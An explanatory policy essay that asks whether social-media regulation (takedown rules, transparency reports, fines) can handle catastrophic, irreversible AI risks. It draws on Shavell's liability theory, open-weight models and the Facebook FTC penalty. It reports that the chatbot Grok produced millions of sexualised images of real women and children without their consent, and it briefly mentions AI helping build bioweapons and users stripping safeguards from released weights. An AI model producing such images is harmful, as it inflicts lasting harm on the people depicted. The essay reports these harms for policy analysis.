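# Diffuse social media harms and catastrophic, irreversible AI harms: do the same rules work for both?

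## Two kinds of harm and the rules written for each

Most regulation of social media consists of after-the-fact ("ex post") rules, which apply once someone has suffered harm or a company has broken a duty. It relies largely on three tools. Under notice-and-takedown, a platform must remove a specific post or image once someone reports it. In transparency reports, a platform publishes regular figures on what it removed and why. Fines make a company pay for a breach that has already happened. Before-the-fact ("ex ante") rules require a company to pass a test, obtain a licence or meet a safety standard before it goes ahead, as drug makers must. Social platforms rarely faced such rules.

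Some outcomes that people fear from artificial intelligence would be catastrophic, meaning that one event or chain of events would cause very large losses. Some would also be irreversible, meaning that nobody could restore the earlier state, or only at prohibitive cost. An order to remove content does little good after such an event. This raises the questions of whether the tools used to regulate social media platforms can handle AI at all, and whether irreversibility justifies a degree of precaution that those platforms mostly did not face.

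Lawmakers usually approach AI regulation with regret about social media. On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then said that Congress "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Senator Dick Durbin added that the full committee had approved four bills on the abuse of children on social media the week before, after almost two decades of delay. Altman suggested licensing and testing for models above a capability threshold. *Altman enjoys Hill honeymoon phase* (Axios, 2023) listed "social media regrets" first among the hearing's themes.

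Blumenthal's list of dangers included disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment and voice-cloning fraud, and his "biggest nightmare" was mass unemployment. Much of this harm is diffuse, meaning that it is spread over many people, is small for most of them, and adds up over time. *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, a 2024 essay by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier on Schneier on Security, is also largely about diffuse harm. It names five traits that AI shares with social media: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. None of them concerns a sudden disaster. The essay argues that the biggest mistake with social media was to leave it unregulated, and that with AI "it's not too late". *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) applies the same comparison to auditing, privacy and the incentives behind chatbots.

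The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, rejects the comparison as a "false equivalency". Its *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025) argues that nobody can say what the better social media law would have been. Some people wanted platforms to remove more speech and others less, and Congress has wanted a privacy law for years but still cannot agree on one. Rules that pass can also backfire, and ITIF cites a measure against online sex trafficking that put sex workers in danger. The argument is persuasive about speech, where people dispute what counts as harm. It has less force against an engineered pandemic, which nobody wants, although ITIF's point that no one can foresee a technology's effects twenty years out applies there too.

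### Four properties of harm

Calling platform harms diffuse and AI harms catastrophic conflates four properties: how widely a harm spreads, how fast it arrives, how large it can get, and whether anyone can undo it.

Social media and AI look alike in how widely their harms spread. Sanders and Schneier cite a Consumer Reports analysis that found more than 2,200 companies tracked each Facebook user's web activity on Facebook's behalf. Few of those users could point to a loss. The legal scholar Noam Kolt recounts that Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers written by ChatGPT because they looked reliable, were often wrong, and were too numerous for the site to check one by one.

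Both social media and AI can cause harm quickly or slowly. A post can reach a few hundred million people in minutes, while the effects on teenagers' mental health that critics describe would take years to build. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, contrasts a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which leaves little time to respond, with a biased lending system, which does its damage slowly.

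AI could cause larger harms than social media. Incitement to violence in Myanmar is one of the gravest platform crises listed in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025). Vykhrest calls the potential harm from AI "qualitatively different" because social media amplified what users posted, whereas the newest AI systems generate content and act by themselves. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, gives the example of an AI system that helps terrorists build a bioweapon.

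A harm's size does not determine whether it can be reversed. Russian election interference spread through social media platforms, and as Curl and Rozenshtein put it, nobody can "un-vote" an election. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, is suing OpenAI, alleging that a chatbot encouraged him. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes this case among several like it. His death is irreversible, but no statute on catastrophic risk would count it as a catastrophe. The 2008 recession, by contrast, was enormous, but most economies eventually recovered.

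So the split between recoverable platform harms and irreversible AI harms is a hypothesis, which the following cases test. They include a platform harm that nobody could undo and an AI harm that would build up slowly.

Curl and Rozenshtein favour preventive rules where harm is hard to reverse or arrives too fast for a remedy. Such rules require someone to predict the harm, and for a technology with so many uses, the resulting rule may cover far too much. After-the-fact rules let a society learn and adjust, but victims bear the loss first and then have to seek compensation.

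### When lawsuits work better than safety rules

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave a more exact account of this choice in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), a working paper published in a journal in 1984. He named four conditions: whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay in full, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

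The reasoning is easiest to follow in a later survey, Shavell (2005), *Liability for Accidents*. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and h the harm. The best level of care for society is the one that minimizes the total, x + p(x)h. Under strict liability a company pays for all the harm it causes, so it bears that total itself and chooses that level of care without an official having to work out what it is.

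Knowledge, the first condition, therefore favours liability wherever companies know more than officials do, because a court measures the harm that occurred, while a regulator must also estimate what precautions cost and how well they work. Platforms do know more, and they have limited what outsiders can learn. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, recalls that Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021 and that Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023. The gap is wider for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because outsiders can collect what a platform's algorithm shows them, but only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation. The condition therefore favours liability for both platforms and frontier developers. Ramakrishnan finds a serious flaw in that conclusion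 for AI, because the prospect of damages discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers that society depends on them to discover.

The two industries differ more sharply in their ability to pay for harm. Economists call an injurer judgment-proof when it cannot pay for the harm it causes. If its assets, y, are less than h, it minimises x + p(x)y and takes too little care. A platform that harms each user slightly can usually pay; Facebook could afford the $5 billion penalty US regulators imposed in 2019. Ramakrishnan imagines a frontier developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion, under three safety regimes. The first three columns below show his figures, and the last two apply Shavell's formula.

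| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total for society | Total for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive regime. The developer, which can lose no more than its $5 billion, does best with the basic one.

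Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule, under which a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. On these numbers, the developer would adopt the advanced regime if courts were sure to demand it, since $50 million is less than $60 million. If courts demanded the comprehensive regime, the developer would still do better to spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy. For richer companies, this problem starts with much larger catastrophes. Google and Meta, which own social platforms as well as AI laboratories, were each worth a trillion dollars or more by Sanders and Schneier's count.

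The third condition, the chance of escaping suit, counts against relying on liability for platforms. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that people who each lose a little have no reason to hire a lawyer. In the United States, Section 230, which Blumenthal listed among past mistakes, also shields platforms from most claims over what users post. A single AI accident with an obvious culprit would quickly draw plaintiffs, but Kolt expects the largest AI harms to come from many systems and institutions interacting, which would make the culprit hard to identify. In the most extreme case, human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Scientists and industry figures have publicly asked governments to treat that risk as a priority, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025).

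More surprisingly, liability is cheap to run for a rare AI catastrophe, because courts cost money only when harm occurs. Where harm reaches millions of people continuously, a stream of lawsuits probably costs more than the alternatives. Shavell had industrial pollution in mind, but this also describes a social network well.

On this account, two of the four conditions favour regulating platforms in advance, so platforms were never an obvious candidate for after-the-fact rules alone. The case for regulating frontier developers in advance rests mainly on their inability to pay for the harm they could cause. This condition can outweigh the others because any saving on administration is tiny compared with the uncompensated damage from a catastrophe.

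In a companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concluded that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, since regulators lack information and injurers may escape paying. Current disputes are about which to rely on more. Weil puts liability first because it makes developers bear risks they now impose on others. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, writing in Lawfare, would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. The proposal on Oxford Law Blogs tries to repair liability instead, by making frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what any one of them can pay.

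The four conditions do not include irreversibility, and the formula has no separate term for it, only h, a sum of money that stands for the harm. Shavell acknowledges the difficulty of valuing such harm in a small case. If a fire destroys an irreplaceable family photo album, courts are likely to get the damages wrong because no market sets a price for the loss. A separate literature addresses how much to pay to keep a choice open.

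### Risk and uncertainty

This arithmetic assumes the probabilities are known. Economists call a situation risk when people know the probabilities, as insurers roughly do for car accidents, and uncertainty when they don't. Ramakrishnan's 2% and 1% are illustrative assumptions, because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the real figures.

Kolt counts many large-scale AI dangers as "unknown unknowns" that no one can reliably forecast, and he warns that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss what they cannot quantify. He would give worst-case outcomes more weight in cost-benefit analysis. ITIF starts from much the same uncertainty but concludes that governments should first identify specific harms that markets cannot handle. Uncertainty also affects the choice between Shavell's two systems. A regulator who approves products in advance has to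 decide which risks are acceptable while experts still disagree about their size. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that liability does not require experts to agree beforehand. Even under liability, though, a developer that misjudges the danger will take the wrong amount of care.

Social media's harms were also uncertain at first. Complaints, leaks and lawsuits gradually gave regulators evidence, though people still disagree about what it proves. Regulators can learn this way only when harms recur and society can survive them. Evidence from a single, irreversible catastrophe would come too late, so regulators have to rely on tests, forecasts and near misses. A near miss is an incident that did limited damage but could plausibly have been far worse.

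## Notice-and-takedown, and AI models that cannot be recalled

Notice-and-takedown spares platforms from checking everything their users upload. The arrangement began with copyright and spread to most other kinds of illegal content.

### From report to appeal

Section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) set the pattern for notice-and-takedown. A copyright owner who finds a pirated film on a video site sends the site a signed notice that identifies the film, gives its location and declares a good-faith belief that the use is unlawful. The site doesn't have to judge the claim. It owes no damages for its user's infringement if it removes the film promptly, but it risks a lawsuit if it ignores the notice. After removing the film, the site tells the uploader, who can send a counter-notice swearing that the removal was a mistake. The site then has to put the film back 10 to 14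 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the copyright owner goes to court.

Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) extends notice-and-takedown to anything illegal under EU or national law, from counterfeit goods to hate speech. Anyone can file a report, giving reasons and the exact web address. The platform must confirm receipt, decide in a timely and careful way, and tell the person its decision. The DSA sets no deadline in hours. The platform's review of the report matters more than under US copyright law, because the platform risks liability only if a careful reader could see that the content was illegal without a detailed legal analysis. Other articles entitle the uploader to a statement of reasons and an appeal, first to the platform and then to an independent dispute body.

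The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) is narrower and faster. It covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including "digital forgeries" made with AI. That person, or a representative, sends a signed request with enough detail to find the image. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

The Act's removal provisions include no appeal for the uploader. A platform that deletes a lawful image in good faith is immune from claims over the deletion. If it leaves an unlawful image up, it may have to pay up to $53,088 per violation, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). A cautious company will therefore delete images with little checking. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, also objects that the removal system may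 cover more content than the Act's criminal provisions do.

The first person convicted under those criminal provisions, James Strahler of Ohio, received a 15-year prison sentence in September 2026, as Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. He had pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. The Act's maximum for publishing a forgery is two years if it shows an adult and three if it shows a child, so the other crimes probably account for most of the sentence. The case also moved slowly. Police first charged Strahler in January 2025 and released him, and he went on harassing his victims. The FBI took over only after more women came forward in June.

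Congress gave platforms a year to prepare, so their duty to remove images began on May 19, 2026. Within days the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC told them they appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal. The letters were its first step against platforms under the Act, but they were not formal findings. A takedown law fits an image generator awkwardly, because a nudify site that added a working complaint form would seem to meet this duty and could still make the pictures.

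### What removal depends on

Takedown works well when the harm comes from an identifiable item, someone notices that item in time, and removing it prevents most of the damage. A pirated film meets these conditions fairly well. It has a title and a web address, the copyright owner has money and a reason to look for it, and the owner loses sales mainly while the copy is available.

How well notice-and-takedown limits harm depends mostly on timing. Chiao and Harel (2023), in *Content Moderation Online*, classify a system of user flagging and quick removal by the platform as formally after-the-fact, but close to prevention if it works fast enough. If a platform removes an intimate image before anyone opens it, the person shown suffers little harm, but if removal takes a day, strangers may already have saved copies.

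### The Grok images

In late 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its chatbot Grok an image-editing feature. Grok was built into the social network X, so users could reply to a stranger's photo with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the result. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of them sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also included men and children in its estimate. Based on a sample of 20,000 images, it estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*).

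Each picture on X was an identifiable item, so the first assumption held. Noticing the pictures in time was much harder. The Center estimates that Grok made about 190 sexualised images a minute. At that rate, it would have made more than half a million others in the 48 hours that the Take It Down Act allows for removing one. Some images were also out of public view, and victims can't report images they don't know exist. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse imagery, which found that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

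X's removals were late and incomplete. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on January 15. The sample contained only about a hundred such images, so the percentage is rough. One of them was a girl's "before-school selfie", which Grok had edited to show her in a bikini. Even after X took down a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it.

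Better removal would have helped, but it could not have restored what the people in the pictures had lost. Anyone who saved an image could post it on another site, where the victim would have to find and report it again. A requirement to remove identical copies would not cover a slightly altered one. A platform also cannot make classmates or colleagues forget what they saw. The images spread across a huge number of people, as diffuse harm does, yet the harm to an individual victim could be serious and irreversible.

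American victims could not yet use the Take It Down Act's removal process, which would not take effect for another four months. Even then, it might not have covered many of the pictures. The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from an earlier federal law, which requires nudity, sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct. An ordinary bikini picture would probably not qualify, however humiliating.

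Regulators reacted quickly at first, but decisions took far longer. Ofcom (2026), Britain's media regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Several countries banned Grok, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). In February Ofcom set out the limits of Britain's Online Safety Act for AI chatbots. Its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), still listed the inquiry as open in mid-October, when Ofcom had just begun deciding whether X broke the law. The European Commission had not decided its own case by December 3, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle also found that X's yearly risk reports under the DSA had never mentioned Grok.

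The company itself could act much faster. X placed its first limits on the feature around January 8, and a week later it told Ofcom that it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. It could do this because Grok ran on servers the company controlled, so one change applied to every user at once.

Even so, the fix was partial. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform in June. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, described findings that Grok still sexualised people in photos even when users told it the subjects had not consented.

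Lawmakers and regulators have since moved towards prevention. In September 2026 Ofcom told platforms they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images from spreading. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in early December. Chiao and Harel's analysis supports this in principle, because they think prevention suits narrowly defined, high-stakes acts about which people broadly agree. Sexualised pictures of children meet the condition of broad agreement, since hardly anyone defends them.

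It is difficult to write a narrow enough rule. Minnesota banned nudification technology, and xAI sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the tools but considers the ban "ridiculously overbroad" and probably unconstitutional. Vergnolle doubts that new bans are the best answer, since the EU has yet to enforce the rules it already had.

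### Models published as open weights

Some scholars would extend platform rules to AI generally. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, treats chatbots as the next step after search engines and social networks, and considers the DSA a better fit for them than the EU's AI Act. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, draw on their work for the board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. They want chatbot users to be able to object to false or harmful answers and get a reply, and companies to stop their bots from regenerating removed material.

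These proposals make sense for a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can filter answers, suspend an abusive user, correct a fault or retire the model. These measures all require an operator between the model and the user.

An open-weight model may have no such operator. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it responds. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can download the file and run the model privately. The developer can later shut down its own hosted version, delete the download page and stop issuing updates, but it can't delete the copies people already have or force those people to install a safer version. Anyone with the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards.

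In 2024, the AI video company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular open image generator, from its page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Other people had copies, and one soon appeared on another page of the same site. Sam Altman cited the same problem in July 2025, when he delayed OpenAI's first open-weight language model in years for more safety tests. He said the company could not pull weights back once they were out.

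All three assumptions behind takedown fail, or nearly fail, for a released AI model. The model file is an identifiable item, but the harm comes from what people do with it, and they can use it to produce any number of different outputs. If someone uses the model on a private computer to plan an attack, there is no post for a bystander to see and report. Deleting the file from a website stops some new downloads but doesn't affect people who already have a copy. Even if a court ordered every major website to remove the model, it might still not know how many copies remained.

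How much this matters depends on what open models can do. In late 2026 the best ones, which come from Chinese developers, were still some months behind the best closed models. A lag of many years would keep the most dangerous abilities with companies that could still restrict access. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models took about three months on average to match the best closed ones. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated a lag of about a year.

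Benchmark averages are an imperfect guide to any particular danger, since an open model may catch up with closed models in programming before it does in virology. But a lag of months means that a safeguard on a closed model protects for only a limited time. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in the spring, defenders may have until the autumn or winter before an open model has it too, and nobody can withdraw an open model after its release.

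### The case for open release

People who think in terms of takedown tend to overlook the large benefits of open release. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to a technology company. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, including for safety, which they can't do through a chat window. A small firm or a poor country can adapt a model without asking permission or depending on a supplier that may raise prices. Open weights also weaken lock-in and monopoly, two of the traits that Sanders and Schneier most dislike in social media.

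Supporters add that critics often measure the risk wrongly. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue for measuring marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. If an open model gives an attacker instructions that are already in a library, releasing the model adds little risk. They found that much of the research on misuse had not made this comparison. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar view in July 2024, when it advised the government to monitor open models and hold off on restricting them.

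Before OpenAI released its open-weight model in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as harmful as they could make it in biology and hacking, and compared it with other models. This version was slightly more capable in biology than existing open models, but remained below the company's own threshold for high risk. The test was fully before-the-fact, because OpenAI could still have decided against release. However, it is only as good as the researchers' attempts to make the model dangerous, and outsiders may find better methods later.

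Marginal risk is the right measure for a single release, but it can miss the total risk from a series of releases. Each new open model becomes part of what is already available, so the next developer compares its model with a more dangerous starting point. If ten releases in a row each raise the yearly chance of a disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, each looks almost harmless compared with the last, but together they add a full percentage point. A company that noticed this trend could restrict older models it hosts, but open weights cannot be recalled once they are released.

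In a staged release, a developer tries to learn more about a model before taking a permanent step. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early text generator, publishing the smallest version in February 2019 and progressively larger ones until November, while watching for misuse between releases. A developer can also offer a model through its own servers for some months, see how people abuse it, and publish the weights only if the results are reassuring. The hosted period reveals less about what people will do once they can alter the model, but the developer can still stop offering it.

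That control lasts only as long as the weights stay private. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a language model, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum, and people who had never applied began running the model on their own computers.

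## Facebook's $5 billion penalty and what fines can deter

A fine cannot undo a breach of privacy, so it has to work beforehand, by giving companies that expect to be fined a reason to avoid breaches. The best-known test of this on a social platform is the $5 billion penalty that Facebook accepted in 2019.

### The 2012 order and Cambridge Analytica

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about who could see their information. When someone installed a game or quiz on Facebook, its developer could also collect data about that person's friends, including those who had restricted their settings. Facebook settled, and the resulting order became final in August 2012. It barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy controls and required it to run a privacy programme that an outside firm would assess every two years.

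The order carried no fine. *Facebook's $5 Billion Privacy Settlement with the Federal Trade Commission* (Linebaugh, 2019), a briefing for Congress, explains that the FTC cannot seek a monetary penalty for a first deceptive practice. The agency can ask a court to make the company stop or give up its profits, but it can seek penalties only from a company that breaks an existing order.

According to the FTC, Facebook soon violated the order. Its main privacy page had warned users that their friends' apps could collect their data, but Facebook removed the warning four months after the order became final. In 2014 it promised to end this access, yet it let existing developers continue for another year and some favoured ones until June 2018. The FTC also alleged that Facebook's treatment of developers who broke its rules often depended on how much money they brought in.

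In March 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Most of them had never taken the quiz but were friends of people who had. Facebook later put the number affected at up to 87 million. The FTC opened an investigation, and in July 2019 its commissioners voted 3–2 to settle.

### What the settlement bought

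The majority's *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019) put the penalty at about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, or roughly a month's sales, and 23% of its profit. The penalty was also more than 20 times the largest fine at the time under Europe's data protection law.

The settlement imposed conditions for 20 years. Facebook had to review the privacy risks of every new or altered product before launching it, and write down its reasoning. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify every quarter that the privacy programme complied, and he could face criminal penalties for a false certificate. A committee of independent directors would oversee the programme. The FTC thus used a penalty for past violations to obtain something close to preventive regulation.

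Chopra (2019), one of the two dissenters, argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that the rule would barely constrain Facebook, because the company would still decide how much data to collect. He compared it to telling carmakers to document the pros and cons of seat belts instead of installing them. An outside firm was already assessing Facebook under the 2012 order while the violations went on.

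Chopra objected to the sum, arguing that a penalty should exceed what a company gained by breaking the law, because otherwise the company can break even. In 2012 the FTC had fined Google $22.5 million over a violation that earned it an estimated $4 million at most. The majority gave no such estimate for Facebook, and Chopra believed the company's gains were well above $5 billion. The settlement also released Facebook and its executives from all claims that they had broken the 2012 order before June 2019, including claims over violations the FTC had not discovered. The other dissenter, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, wanted to take the company and Zuckerberg to court, according to MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court*.

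The FTC majority replied that a court would probably have awarded less. In the largest comparable case, a judge had fined the broadcaster Dish Network $168 million when the theoretical maximum was $727 billion. The majority added that only Congress could decide how much data a company may collect. These are good reasons for settling, given the FTC's powers, but they don't show that the settlement would deter anyone.

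Some critics thought the FTC had gone too far. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Facebook's $5 Billion Privacy Fine Almost Certainly Too High* called the sum remarkably high under the circumstances. TechFreedom's *Facebook just bought a $5 billion moat around its business model* doubted that the 2012 order covered the Cambridge Analytica affair. If it did not, the FTC could not have fined Facebook for the affair.

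Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked. Facebook had warned investors three months earlier to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the rise may only reflect their relief that the matter was over. It does not prove that the fine was trivial, though people often cite it as proof.

The company's later conduct is better evidence of the penalty's effect. Facebook, now called Meta, said in January 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. It also shut down Facebook's facial recognition system in 2021, though it was facing lawsuits over that as well. Its business model did not change. Revenue grew from $55.8 billion in 2018 to about $200 billion in 2025, and nearly all of it still came from targeted advertising. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the new order too and proposed to ban it from profiting from minors' data. Meta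 denied the accusation. The FTC's *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc* (2025) shows that the agency was still ruling on its power to modify the order in January 2025.

### Fines and verdicts since 2025

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company can be fined for its first breach, and a very large platform can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission first used this power on December 5, 2025, when it fined X €120 million after a two-year investigation. X had sold "verified" badges without properly checking buyers' identities, kept an inadequate public record of its advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted data. X challenged the fine in court. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's compliance plan, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

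Days later the Commission fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal goods, as Stan (2026) reported in *AliExpress fine*. This was the largest fine under the Act so far. AliExpress has 193 million users in the EU, according to South China Morning Post's *EU fines AliExpress US$630 million over illegal products* (2026), so the fine came to less than €3 per user. It was also less than 1% of the annual revenue of AliExpress's parent, Alibaba.

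The Commission has also targeted platform design. In July 2026 it issued preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram are addictive by design. Meta could face a fine of up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, *EU*, 2026) unless it disables autoplay and infinite scroll. In November the Commission told TikTok to change its "For You" feed, which may draw users down a "rabbit hole" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). It can now act against AI companies too, having added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

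American plaintiffs tried to get around Section 230 by attacking the design of the products instead of what users had posted. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety on its platforms and ordered it to pay $375 million in civil penalties. A day later a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had become hooked on their apps as a child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Meta said it would appeal the New Mexico verdict, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal the Los Angeles one.

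Meta earns $375 million in about 16 hours. The Los Angeles award is even smaller, but lawyers had chosen that case as a test for a large group of similar ones. If 2,000 other plaintiffs each won $6 million, the awards would total $12 billion, about the highest fine the EU could impose on Meta.

### How large a fine should be

Economists usually judge sums like these by a standard from A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell's *Punitive Damages* (1998). If wrongdoers were always caught, making them pay for the harm would be enough to deter them. Since some escape, those who are caught must pay more. The right sum is f = h/q, where h is the harm and q is the chance of being caught.

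If a breach does $1 billion of harm and the company has a 25% chance of being caught, the fine should be $4 billion. A company that commits four such breaches will on average pay once, and that payment covers the harm from all four. The company then has the same reason to avoid the harm as if it had suffered the loss itself.

Chopra's standard differs because it bases the fine on the company's gains. Under a fine based on harm, a company can still profit from harmful conduct if it gains more than others lose. A fine that reliably exceeds the gain removes that incentive, but it must also account for the chance that the company won't be caught. Google's penalty was about 5.6 times its estimated gain, so it would have removed the expected profit only if Google's chance of being caught was above 18%.

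Nobody published figures for the harm (h) or the chance of being caught (q) in the Facebook case. If Facebook had a 25% chance of being caught, $5 billion would be the right penalty for $1.25 billion of harm, or just under $7 for each of the 185 million people in the United States and Canada who used Facebook daily. Diffuse harm like this is hard to price. Someone who thinks the loss of privacy was worth less than that should agree that the fine was too high, while someone who counts damage to an election will think it far too low. The five factors that American courts weigh when setting such penalties include the company's good faith and its ability to pay, but not the chance of being caught.

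There is some evidence that companies make this calculation themselves. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about scam advertisements. In one, Meta estimated that the legally riskiest of these ads brought in $3.5 billion every six months, and that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. Meta said the documents gave a selective view. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission stated that the risk from scam advertisements had remained "largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual risk reports (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

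These failures could be fixed in principle. Facebook was worth more than $500 billion in 2019 and could have paid a much larger fine. Lawmakers could raise the ceilings on fines, and regulators could investigate more often, which would raise q.

### When the company cannot pay

Cambridge Analytica, by contrast, filed for bankruptcy within two months of the scandal, so a large fine would have had little effect on it. The FTC's settlements with the company's former chief executive and the developer of the quiz restricted how they could do business.

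As Ramakrishnan's figures showed, even a rich frontier AI developer can be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough. A company worth $100 billion might do work that carries a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. The company can lose no more than the $100 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $100 million, or 1% of the expected harm. The table applies the same 0.1% chance to smaller disasters and assumes that courts always identify the culprit.

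| Harm if it happens | Expected harm | Company's expected loss | Share of the risk it feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $100 million | 10% |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $100 million | 1% |

Once the harm exceeds $100 billion, a worse disaster costs the company nothing extra. Suppose the company could halve the chance of the $10 trillion disaster by spending $1 billion on safety. This would save society $5 billion in expected harm but save the company only $50 million, so the company would not spend the money.

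Raising the fine does not help if the company can't pay it. If the company had a 50% chance of escaping blame, the formula would call for a fine of $20 trillion. The company still couldn't pay more than $100 billion, and its chance of escaping would reduce its expected loss to $50 million. In general, a company worth y, with a probability q of being held responsible, bears the whole risk only if the harm is no greater than q × y. A company worth $3 trillion would bear up to 30% of the risk of a $10 trillion harm, and other people would still bear most of it.

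A legal ceiling on fines has the same effect on a company that could afford more. With a maximum fine of $12 billion and a 25% chance of being caught, Meta's expected fine could not exceed $3 billion, however much harm a breach did. For most breaches by a platform, that may be enough. A nuclear accident can do more harm, but American law caps the industry's liability at the insurance available to it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that this cap does nothing to limit the harm itself. The United States also licenses and inspects reactors, so it does not rely on liability alone to keep them safe.

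If the harm is extreme enough, even 1% is too high an estimate, because there may be no court left to collect. A disaster that destroyed the government or put someone above the law would be enough, even if humanity survived.

### Other things companies fear

Fines are only part of what a company stands to lose. In the ten days after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, Facebook's market value fell by more than $80 billion, many times the later penalty. Investors did not wait for proof of a violation or a settlement. But the shares had recovered by mid-May.

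Damage to a company's reputation can make up for weak fines when the harm is moderate. It can't solve the problem in the table, because a share price cannot fall below zero. The losses imposed by customers, investors and courts all come out of the company's $100 billion value, so together they can't exceed it.

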